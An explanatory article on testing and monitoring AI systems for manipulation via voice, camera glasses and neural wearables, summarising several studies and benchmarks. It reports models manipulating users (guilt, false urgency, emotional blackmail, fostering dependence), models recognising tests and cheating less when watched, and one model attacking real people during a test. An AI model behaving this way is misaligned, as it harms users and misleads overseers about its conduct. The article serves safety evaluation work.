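# Testing before release or monitoring after it: how to catch AI manipulation through voice, sensors and brain signals

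## What are the two approaches, and what is a new channel for manipulation?

An AI system manipulates a person when it changes what they believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Developers of chatbots and assistants mostly test for this before release, by running the system through a fixed set of written scenarios and scoring its answers. A second approach is to release the product in stages and, once people are using it, track usage data, how users are faring and reports of harm. Most of the research so far concerns text conversations, but products on sale in late 2026 also hold spoken conversations, carry cameras and read electrical signals from wrist muscles. These give an AI system information about people, and ways of reaching them, that written scenarios do not contain. People disagree about how much testing before release can cover in such products, and how much has to wait until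 they are in use.

### What counts as manipulation

Nearly every useful answer from an assistant influences somebody, so a definition of manipulation has to separate bad influence from the ordinary kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, then distinguishes kinds of influence by how they work. Rational persuasion has open goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons. The person can think these over, and changes their mind only if they still find the case convincing. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception, deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion differs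 from manipulation because it forcibly restricts what the person can choose, and nudging differs because it changes how the choices are laid out.

Suppose a man asks his bank's assistant whether to move his savings into a riskier fund. If the assistant sets out the fund's past gains and losses and he moves the money, it has persuaded him rationally, even if the fund later falls. If it invents a record of high returns, it has deceived him. If it freezes his account until he agrees, it has coerced him. If it ticks the box for the riskier fund in advance, it has nudged him. The case is harder to classify if the assistant keeps returning to how he will feel when he can't pay for his children's education. It may say nothing false, and a father may have good reason to think about his children. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the appeal informs his thinking or replaces it, which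 is difficult to tell from a transcript.

The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because it is unclear what a language model does deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by counting eight manipulative cues that an observer can see in a model's responses, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, and a false sense of urgency.

They also separate two harms. Process harm is the bypassing, which occurs in every case of manipulation, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only when the attempt changes a belief or behaviour in a way that is bad for the person. The saver suffers only process harm if he ignores the guilt, or if he gives in and the fund happens to suit him.

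Propensity, how often a system uses manipulative tactics, is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy, how much the system's influence changes what people believe or do, is a proxy for outcome harm. It is an imperfect one, since it includes participants persuaded by a good argument as well as those who give way to pressure. The distinction between the measures matters partly because propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

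Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so the law is mostly concerned with outcomes. Before release, testers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it. They can observe the process directly but can study outcomes only in a mild and artificial form, such as whether a participant gives up part of a small bonus. After release the position is roughly reversed, because real outcomes exist but it is hard to show that the system caused them.

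### The test suite and the four methods used after release

A test suite is a fixed set of scenarios and scoring rules that a developer or outside evaluator uses to test a system before release. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes the usual form: fixed items, stable scoring rules and isolated trials. This format makes results reproducible, because two laboratories can put the same questions to two models and compare the answers. It is poorly suited to conversation, where trust changes and earlier statements create expectations.

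Newer suites are meant to fix this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) contains 809 metrics for what a model should or should not do. For example, completing a student's task without any teaching counts against the model, while guiding the student's own reasoning counts in its favour. A language model plays a teenage or adult user in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another language model judges the transcript. The conversations have several turns because some behaviour becomes worrying only when repeated. Encouraging a user to come back, for instance, may be harmless in a single reply but not in every one.

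Even so, Akbulut and colleagues object to benchmarks with simulated users because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a real person's mind. These benchmarks can record attempts at manipulation but can't measure whether they work. Their own evaluation used 10,101 human participants instead. This is also testing before release, but it is much more expensive.

The four methods used after release differ in what they observe and when:

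- Staged rollout is release to successively larger groups of users, in which the provider observes how each group gets on before deciding to go on, hold or withdraw.
- Telemetry is data that the provider collects automatically from the first day of use, such as the length of sessions or the content of conversations.
- Wellbeing metrics record how users fare, for instance how lonely or how dependent on the product they are, usually through questions put to them at intervals of weeks or months.
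- An incident report records one particular harm or near miss, after somebody has noticed it, and goes to the provider, a regulator or a public database.

The usual umbrella term for all this is post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition therefore includes the first small step of a staged rollout. The report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, not social and economic indicators.

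*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) defines monitoring more broadly. It distinguishes information about how an application is used from information about its impacts and incidents, including surveys of affected populations, and argues that governments should link the two. A log can show that a million people discussed their savings with an assistant, and a survey can show that many of them regret a decision, but neither alone connects the regret to the assistant.

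### New signals and new ways to act

A channel is a route by which a system receives signals from a person or acts on them. In a text chat, both happen mainly through written words. A new channel can add a new signal from the user, a new way to act on the user, or both. These additions raise different worries. The system may learn from a new signal that someone is tired, hesitant or alone, and a new way to act may let it influence them in ways that the wording of a message does not show.

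The history of ChatGPT's voice feature shows the difference. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the first version chained three models together. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Because the language model worked from a transcript, it was unlikely to pick up a tremor in the voice, so voice was mostly a new way for the system to act. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model but waited for the user to stop speaking. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it is talking. Many times a second, it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and it can murmur "mhmm" while the user goes on. The system now receives signals and acts at the same time, so a hesitation can affect its behaviour before the user has finished the sentence.

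| Kind of device | New signal from the user | New way to act on the user | A current product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Tone, pace, pauses, background sound | A warm or urgent voice, and the timing of speech and interruptions | GPT‑Live in ChatGPT Voice |
| Sensing | Surroundings and activity, and gaze where a device tracks the eyes | Prompts timed to what the person is doing or looking at | Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) glasses |
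| Neural | Activity of the muscles or the brain | Electrical stimulation, in devices capable of it | Meta Neural Band, which reads muscle signals |

Voice is the furthest along. OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through Voice, Dictation and similar features. Other companies can build on the same model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says developers can shape an agent's tone, pace and conversational style through its standing instructions. How a voice product speaks to people is therefore partly up to a company that did not train the model and may not have run the original tests.

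Glasses with a camera are a clear example of sensing. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a summary of Meta's September announcements, lists the third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses as on sale from $449, along with a cheaper audio-only pair. Both can talk to the person wearing them, but only the pair with a camera can capture the scene in front of the wearer.

The Meta Neural Band is a wristband that comes with Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses. It uses surface electromyography, which measures the electrical activity of muscles through sensors on the skin. Meta (2025) describes it as a way to control the glasses silently with small hand gestures. These signals are neural data in the broad sense, because nerves drive the muscles, but measuring them is a long way from reading thoughts. The band can turn finger movements into letters without passing anything about the wearer's mood to an AI model.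 Any influence on the wearer would come through the glasses, which can show messages and text. The grid's neural row includes stimulation of the nervous system as a possibility, but the band does not do this.

The same product is a small example of staged release. In January, Jaloza (2026), in *CES 2026*, presented "neural handwriting" among the new features for the glasses. In August, Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026) reported that Meta had launched it in an early-access programme, which gives a feature to a limited group first.

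Persistent memory is information that a system keeps from one conversation to the next. It is separate from signals and ways to act, and it lets a system use both over time. If a user pauses when mentioning money, the pause can affect only that conversation unless the system has memory, in which case it could raise the subject again on a day when the user sounds tired. ChatGPT Voice supports memory, but that alone does not establish that it stores anything about how a user sounds.

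### What the dispute is about

Testing before release lets a developer fix a problem before any user encounters it, but a test suite covers only what its designers foresaw. If nobody wrote a test for whether the assistant lowers its voice when a user wavers, even a perfect score gives no evidence about that behavior. Monitoring after release covers real use, including uses that nobody planned for, but by the time it finds a problem, people have already been exposed to it.

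Stein and colleagues argue for monitoring on the grounds that risks ultimately arise from use, as systems interact with people and society in ways that information gathered before release can't fully predict. They compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of drugs across the population after approval, and can add a warning label or, in the extreme case, take a drug off the market. The comparison is fair, but drugs reach that stage only after trials on people, so it supports monitoring after release without justifying less testing beforehand. Monitoring also requires providers to anticipate what to record, since a provider that never records tone of voice won't find a harm that depends on it.

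The NIST report helps explain why people now discuss the two approaches together. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts, and on 87 papers. They call evaluation before release valuable but limited. Controlled settings leave out the variety of real interactions. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a test only samples its behaviour. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests. Rao and colleagues conclude that monitoring should complement the tests and that its findings should feed back into them.

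GPT‑Live is one example of this. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests for the launch on synthetic speech and on real recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The tests with real recordings were built around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled poorly, so the use of one voice product supplied test material for the next. OpenAI has also announced longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance on GPT‑Live.

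## What can a test suite find before release?

A test suite can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics in situations the suite's designers thought of. If the developer also recruits human participants, the suite can measure how much the model changes what people believe and do. Counting tactics is much cheaper, so most suites do only that.

### From a scenario to a rate

In a scenario test, the tester sends the model prompts written to bring out one kind of behaviour. A judge, either a person or another language model, checks each response against a written definition of that behaviour. The tester then calculates the percentage of responses in which the judge found it.

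Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *DarkBench* to look for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote prompts by hand, had language models generate more like them, and reviewed the results. The suite has 660 prompts in six categories. "Sneaking", for instance, means changing the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased or summarised, and "user retention" means fostering a false sense of friendship. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three judge models marked every answer, giving 27,720 judgements.

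The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary chats. The average also includes "harmful generation", such as writing a story that somebody could use as misinformation, which doesn't manipulate the person who requested it.

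The judge model is another source of error. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge was more lenient about brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges were. Akbulut and colleagues checked their own judge model against human labels for eight manipulative cues. It matched the labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but only 57.3% on a set made up largely of borderline ones. Experts and lay raters also disagreed on the borderline cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, experts agreed with the judge model at 0.15 and with lay raters at slightly below zero. The bank assistant that keeps bringing up a father's children would probably be a borderline case.

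### Conversations with a simulated user

A single prompt can't reveal a tactic that takes several turns to develop, so *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has two language models talk for four turns. One plays a user with a dilemma and some psychological weak points. The other is the assistant under test, whose main objective is set by an instruction hidden from the user. A judge model then reads the assistant's replies and private reasoning and rates 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

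Yue and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each and scored them for manipulation. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. No model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent appeared mainly in the later turns, so a single-prompt test would miss most of them.

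The suite also scores how well the simulated user kept its own judgement. This score fell steeply as the manipulation score rose, with a correlation of about -0.89. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so the correlation may only reflect how that model expects a manipulated person to behave, rather than show that testers can predict whether manipulation will succeed by counting tactics. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack the irrationality and complex resistance of real ones.

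How the simulated user behaves can change a test's result considerably. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents scored significantly lower when they talked to a model trained to imitate users more realistically. The experiment measured how well agents carried out tasks, not whether they manipulated anyone, but manipulation test suites also depend on simulated users.

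Some newer tests are narrower and are based on what real users do. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, which checks whether an AI system admits it is an AI when asked. It covers five languages and includes both speech and text, whereas DarkBench and CogManip are text only.

### The human study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on people in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 participants), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

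Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments this meant dividing an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments it meant choosing between two invented supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the participant chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
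- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards:** the participant read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to a model.

The chats lasted at least five turns. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and the other involved money. For example, American participants could give up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group, or stake an extra $1 on their investment strategy. The campaign groups and funds were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

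Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. They reported results as odds ratios. In finance, among participants who initially preferred the other fund, 153 switched after reading the cards and 282 did not, giving odds of 0.54. With explicit steering, 327 switched and 175 did not, giving odds of 1.87 and an odds ratio of 3.44. The share who switched rose from 35% to 65%, so participants were about 1.9 times as likely to switch with explicit steering, not 3.44 times.

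The table gives the odds ratios relative to the cards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
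| Belief flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Monetary commitment | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
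| | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model had its largest effects on beliefs about investments. Its effects on actions were smaller, and it clearly affected what people did with money only in finance, where 62% staked some of their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. It had little effect in health, where it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs without explicit steering.

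Akbulut and colleagues point out that part of the gap between domains comes from the cards. The cards strengthened beliefs in 58% of the relevant participants in health but only 17% in finance. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened beliefs in 59% in health and 49% in finance, so its own rate was higher in health. People may have found the focus group reviews on the health cards more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Finance still stands out for flipped beliefs, but the odds ratios depend on the particular cards Gemini was compared with, so they don't measure its power alone.

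The results by country need similar care. Akbulut and colleagues compared how often each outcome occurred after pooling the three conditions, including people who only read cards. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and donate in the policy experiments. The pooled figures show that populations respond differently to one-sided material, but they don't isolate the model's effect in each country.

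The model had a hidden goal in both chat conditions, so the study mostly measures what Gemini 3 Pro can do for someone who wants to steer people. The nearest evidence of what it does without a hidden goal comes from conversations with simulated users, where its instructions were only to help them decide. In those conversations, 1.9% of its responses contained a manipulative cue.

### Why counting tactics is not enough

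The researchers also counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. More than tripling the rate of manipulative responses made little difference at most, though this doesn't prove the effects were equal.

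In health, however, explicit steering changed beliefs significantly more often than non-explicit steering did, though the researchers did not count cues there. The results also varied by cue. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

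This problem affects every suite that scores only a model's outputs, including DarkBench, CogManip and ImpactBench. A lower score means that the model attempted less manipulation, which is worth knowing because bypassing somebody's reasoning is a harm in itself. But a model with half the rate of manipulation doesn't necessarily do half the damage. A developer could get a much better score by removing appeals to guilt and fear, which are easy to spot, even if the model still changed just as many minds.

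A test that measures only efficacy counts people as manipulated even if the model persuaded them with good arguments. To identify harmful manipulation, a tester needs to know both what the model did and how that affected the person.

### What tests do well, and where they stop

Despite these flaws, tests let testers change one thing at a time and get results that others can repeat and compare, which is hard to do with a product in use. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objective information and the user's autonomy first, its scores for emotional blackmail and fostering dependence each fell by more than a point. When they told it to pursue a particular outcome or keep the user talking, both scores rose. The same changes had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A company could use a similar comparison to check its own standing instructions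 before release.

Tests can also limit who is exposed to manipulation. Simulated conversations expose nobody, and human participants have at least agreed to take part in a study, even if they learn its real purpose only afterwards. If the results are bad, the developer can still stop the launch and has time to retrain the model or restrict what it does.

Even in text, however, the tests are much more limited than ordinary use. CogManip's conversations last four turns and ImpactBench's six, while the human study required only five, in a single sitting. None of them can show the effects of talking to the same assistant every evening for months. Researchers also have to keep the stakes small for ethical reasons. DarkBench tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, which can change how a model behaves.

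Simulated users avoid the ethical problem but are less realistic. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation.

Results in one domain also do little to predict results in another. A developer that tested Gemini 3 Pro only on health questions might have concluded that it was barely more persuasive than a set of cards. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing in each high-risk area where people are likely to use a model. For a general assistant there are many such areas, and their own study left out mental health, companionship and romance. It also left out voice and video, which raise separate problems.

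### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. That assumption is less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that three leading developers have seen models mention in their written reasoning that they might be under test.

The model's suspicion was correct, because it was being tested. The important questions are whether it suspects a test less often in real use and whether it behaves differently as a result. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call evaluation awareness necessary for gaming a test. It isn't sufficient, because a model might notice the test and carry on as usual, or it might be just as suspicious of ordinary users and behave equally carefully with them.

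There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, and linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

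One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used only one task, which did not involve manipulation.

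If manipulation follows the same pattern, test suites will underestimate it, so a low score from a model that recognises tests would be weak reassurance. A high score would still be a warning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is simulated. Their recommendation followed an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

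Evaluation awareness probably affects some manipulation tests more than others. A model may recognise a test more easily when it is talking to a stock character with a neatly described weakness than when a real person is typing. In the Gemini study, participants' changes of mind were real whether or not the model detected the test. But detecting it could still have made the model less manipulative, so even those results may understate what it can do.

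Testers could measure the problem by running a manipulation suite with and without a line like peralice's and comparing the rates. Duan and colleagues also recommend suppressing the model's awareness of the test with activation steering, which alters its internal activity while it runs. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator working through an ordinary product doesn't have. Developers may also fail to catch after release what a model hid during testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-release tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

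## Why might voice, sensors and brain signals escape the tests?

The main reason to expect voice, sensors and neural data to escape test suites is that no tester can list all the relevant inputs beforehand. In a written scenario, the tester decides in advance what the model receives, but a system that responds to a live signal may behave differently with each person and at each moment. This argument is partly right, though the number of cases matters less than it first seems.

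### How fast the cases multiply

Suppose the bank's assistant says one harmless sentence: "You could move the money today." Its tone can be neutral, urgent or tender, the time can be morning, afternoon or late night, and the customer can be calm, tired, anxious or lonely. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cases. If every prompt were varied this way, a suite the size of DarkBench, with 660 prompts, would grow to 23,760 tests.

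Even if the words of a conversation stay the same, the tone and the mood can change at every turn. Three tones and four moods give 12 combinations per turn, so a six-turn conversation, the length ImpactBench uses, can go 12⁶ = 2,985,984 ways. Including the three times of day brings the total to almost nine million.

Written text has the same problem, though. There are far more than nine million possible prompts, but text tests are still useful because testers don't need to try them all. A random sample of 1,000 cases gives the overall rate of a behaviour to within about three percentage points, whether there are 36 possible cases or nine million. Testers can also choose 12 of the 36 cases that together include every pairing of tone with mood, tone with time, and mood with time.

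But a sample's results depend on its mix of cases. Testers need data from real use to know how often lonely people talk to the assistant at midnight, and so how much weight to give those conversations. An average can also hide a bad combination of conditions. If the assistant pressures people every time it speaks urgently to a tired customer late at night, but never otherwise, its overall rate across the 36 cases is under 3%.

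The inputs also depend on what the system has just done, which is a harder problem for testers. If the assistant softens its voice, the customer may relax, and the relaxed reply becomes the next input. A recording can't react this way, so the tester needs a person or a convincing simulation of one.

### What a transcript loses

A transcript keeps the words but drops pitch, pace, loudness, pauses and background sound. "I'm fine" looks the same on the page whether a user says it immediately or after a long silence. The assistant's tone is lost too, so a judge reading the transcript can't tell whether it sounded relaxed or urgent.

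*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measand how well audio models respond to what a transcript leaves out. The researchers kept the wording of harmless requests the same and changed only who was speaking, how they spoke or what could be heard in the background. In one test, a child instead of an adult asks how to use a power drill, and a good response recognises that the speaker is a child and suggests finding an adult. The researchers reminded every model that the right answer might depend on the sound. For comparison, they gave text models the same requests with the cue written out, for instance "The speaker is a child".

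The table shows how often a model acknowledged the cue and either added a warning or declined.

| What the audio revealed | Best of eight audio models | Best text result, with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| The speaker is angry and asking about a dangerous tool | 20.0% | 88.8% |
| The speaker is slurring | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| A child is audible in the background | 49.3% | 99.5% |

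The leading models could usually identify the cue when Wang and colleagues asked about it directly. They also had the information needed to respond correctly, but often failed to connect it to the cue. A good score on a written test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to speech.

The same result is mildly reassuring about manipulation, which the benchmark did not test, because a model that ignores anger in a voice isn't exploiting it. That reassurance may not last, because the models in the benchmark came out before GPT‑Live, which processes sound continuously. The models could also already recognise most cues, so a company might be able to make them use those cues just by changing their instructions.

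### Can a model judge speech?

A large spoken test suite needs an automatic judge that can process audio. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested six audio models as judges. They began with 100 safe dialogues of three to ten turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote unsafe replacements in eight categories, including deception, at five levels of severity. A speech generator then read each replacement in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 dialogues, each with a single unsafe turn. The judges scored the dialogues for safety from 0 to 1, using the transcript, the audio or both.

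Ivry and Watanabe measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the smallest drop in average score, across severity levels, from the safe dialogues to the unsafe ones. Specificity is the share of pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

In the full comparison, a text-only Llama model was more sensitive than three audio models, scoring 0.457 with a perfect transcript against 0.280 for the best audio model. With automatic transcripts, Llama's sensitivity fell to between 0.282 and 0.288, although the software got only about 2% to 5% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Most of the evidence was probably in a few of those words. Audio helped more with ranking. For deception, specificity rose from about 0.61 with transcripts alone to about 0.76 with transcripts and audio.

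The researchers ran matched controls with the same text to find out whether the judges were responding to delivery or just to words. They also scrambled the audio by reversing it in 160-millisecond slices, which destroys the words but keeps the rhythm and the rise and fall in loudness. Two of the three audio models reacted to the delivery, but it didn't improve their judgement. MERaLiON-2 lost 0.055 in sensitivity with clear audio and 0.088 with scrambled audio, while Qwen2-Audio became worse at ranking severity. The third model, Audio Flamingo 3, hardly changed in sensitivity.

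A developer therefore can't assume that access to sound makes a judge better. The benchmark also doesn't show whether a judge would notice the hardest case for manipulation, harmless words spoken in a way that puts pressure on someone, because all its unsafe turns contain unsafe words.

### Does a synthetic voice change what people do?

In a small experiment reported in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) played synthetic female voices in Mandarin to 36 people who were shopping or asking questions. An authoritative voice raised selection of the target option from 22.7% to 77.3% in question-answering and from 2.9% to 61.7% in shopping. Participants often didn't notice the influence. Friendly and emotional voices tended to work best at moderate strength, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance.

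The size of these effects is very uncertain because the experiment involved only 36 people making choices in a laboratory. But it does suggest that delivery can influence choices in ways a transcript wouldn't show.

*The Sound of Persuasion* reports a much larger experiment on a different feature of the voice, whether it sounds male or female. AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions and a randomly assigned male or female voice. Neither voice was more persuasive on average, but the average concealed that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

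The most persuasive voice may also vary from listener to listener. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people trusted and liked voices more when the voices resembled their own. If an assistant copied features of each user's voice, a test with one standard voice would miss the effect. However, the experiments measured trust and liking, which don't always change people's minds.

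It is less clear whether speech is more persuasive than text overall. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), spoken conversations with AI persuaders changed people's views more than control conversations did, but only 24 people took part and they could also read a transcript. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), recent large studies of political messages found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

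None of these experiments tested whether an assistant becomes more persuasive by adjusting its voice in response to the listener's voice. The coverage argument relies on that possibility, which remains conjecture.

### How well can a system read a mood?

A system has to detect a person's mood before it can adapt to it. Published accuracies for emotion recognition from speech often exceed 90%, but many come from tests in which the same speakers appear in the training and test data. A model can then score well by learning how each speaker sounds when angry, without learning what anger sounds like in general.

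*Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) retrained seven published models and tested each on both familiar and unfamiliar speakers. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower on unfamiliar speakers. In the worst case, it fell from 88% to 25%, while guessing would give about 14%. The most robust model fell from 97% to 90% on one dataset, but from 84% to 59% on another.

Most of the recordings were of actors, and several of the models were small by current standards, so the latest assistants may do better than these figures. But models also perform poorly on recordings from a different collection than the one they were trained on. In *SETEAB* (2026), the best of four models averaged 37.53% on such recordings.

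The models did much better on voices they already knew, and an assistant that someone uses every day has plenty of chances to learn one voice. It would still need some indication of what the person was feeling, such as what they said or did next. If it had one, a test on strangers would underestimate how well it could eventually read a regular user's mood.

Inaccurate emotion detection can still cause harm. An assistant that wrongly infers that a customer is anxious may adopt a soothing voice and keep trying to persuade them.

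The camera on camera glasses usually faces away from the wearer, so it captures a shop shelf or a companion's face but misses the wearer's expression. Some devices also track the eyes, but *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, a review of studies that combine eye tracking with brain recordings, found that few studies tested their models on new people, and those that did typically reported lower accuracy. None of this work documents a case of manipulation through glasses or another wearable.

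### What consumer neurotechnology can read

Wristbands that measure muscle signals are good at reading intended movements. In *LowKeyEMG* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), people typed one-handed without a keyboard at an average of 23.3 words per minute. The system used only seven gestures because decoding the full alphabet was still unreliable. Six months later, *From Muscle to Text with MyoText* (2026) reported decoding the full alphabet with errors in 5.4% of characters on recordings from 30 users, compared with 64% for an earlier method. Like the Meta Neural Band, though, these systems decode finger movements, which is far from reading moods.

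Headsets are more relevant to the worry about moods. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Companies are building EEG into headphones, earbuds and glasses, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas*. Neurable, a neurotechnology company, claims that such wearables can reliably measure focus, mental fatigue and workload.

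Independent evidence gives some support to the simpler measurements. A review, *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, describes an in-ear device that detected drowsiness with about 93% accuracy, but in only nine people doing tasks designed to make them sleepy. Emotions are harder to detect, and according to *Fear-EEG-AI*, EEG can't clearly separate fear from acute stress, intense anger, surprise or mental effort. Consumer headsets typically have 8 to 14 channels, compared with 32 to 256 in research equipment. *Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* lists movement, loose contact and electrical interference among the problems outside the laboratory.

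Implants record more detailed signals from inside the skull. Researchers have used them to decode intended movements and attempted speech in people with paralysis. The implants are medical devices for small numbers of patients. Decoding attempted speech is also different from detecting that someone is easy to persuade.

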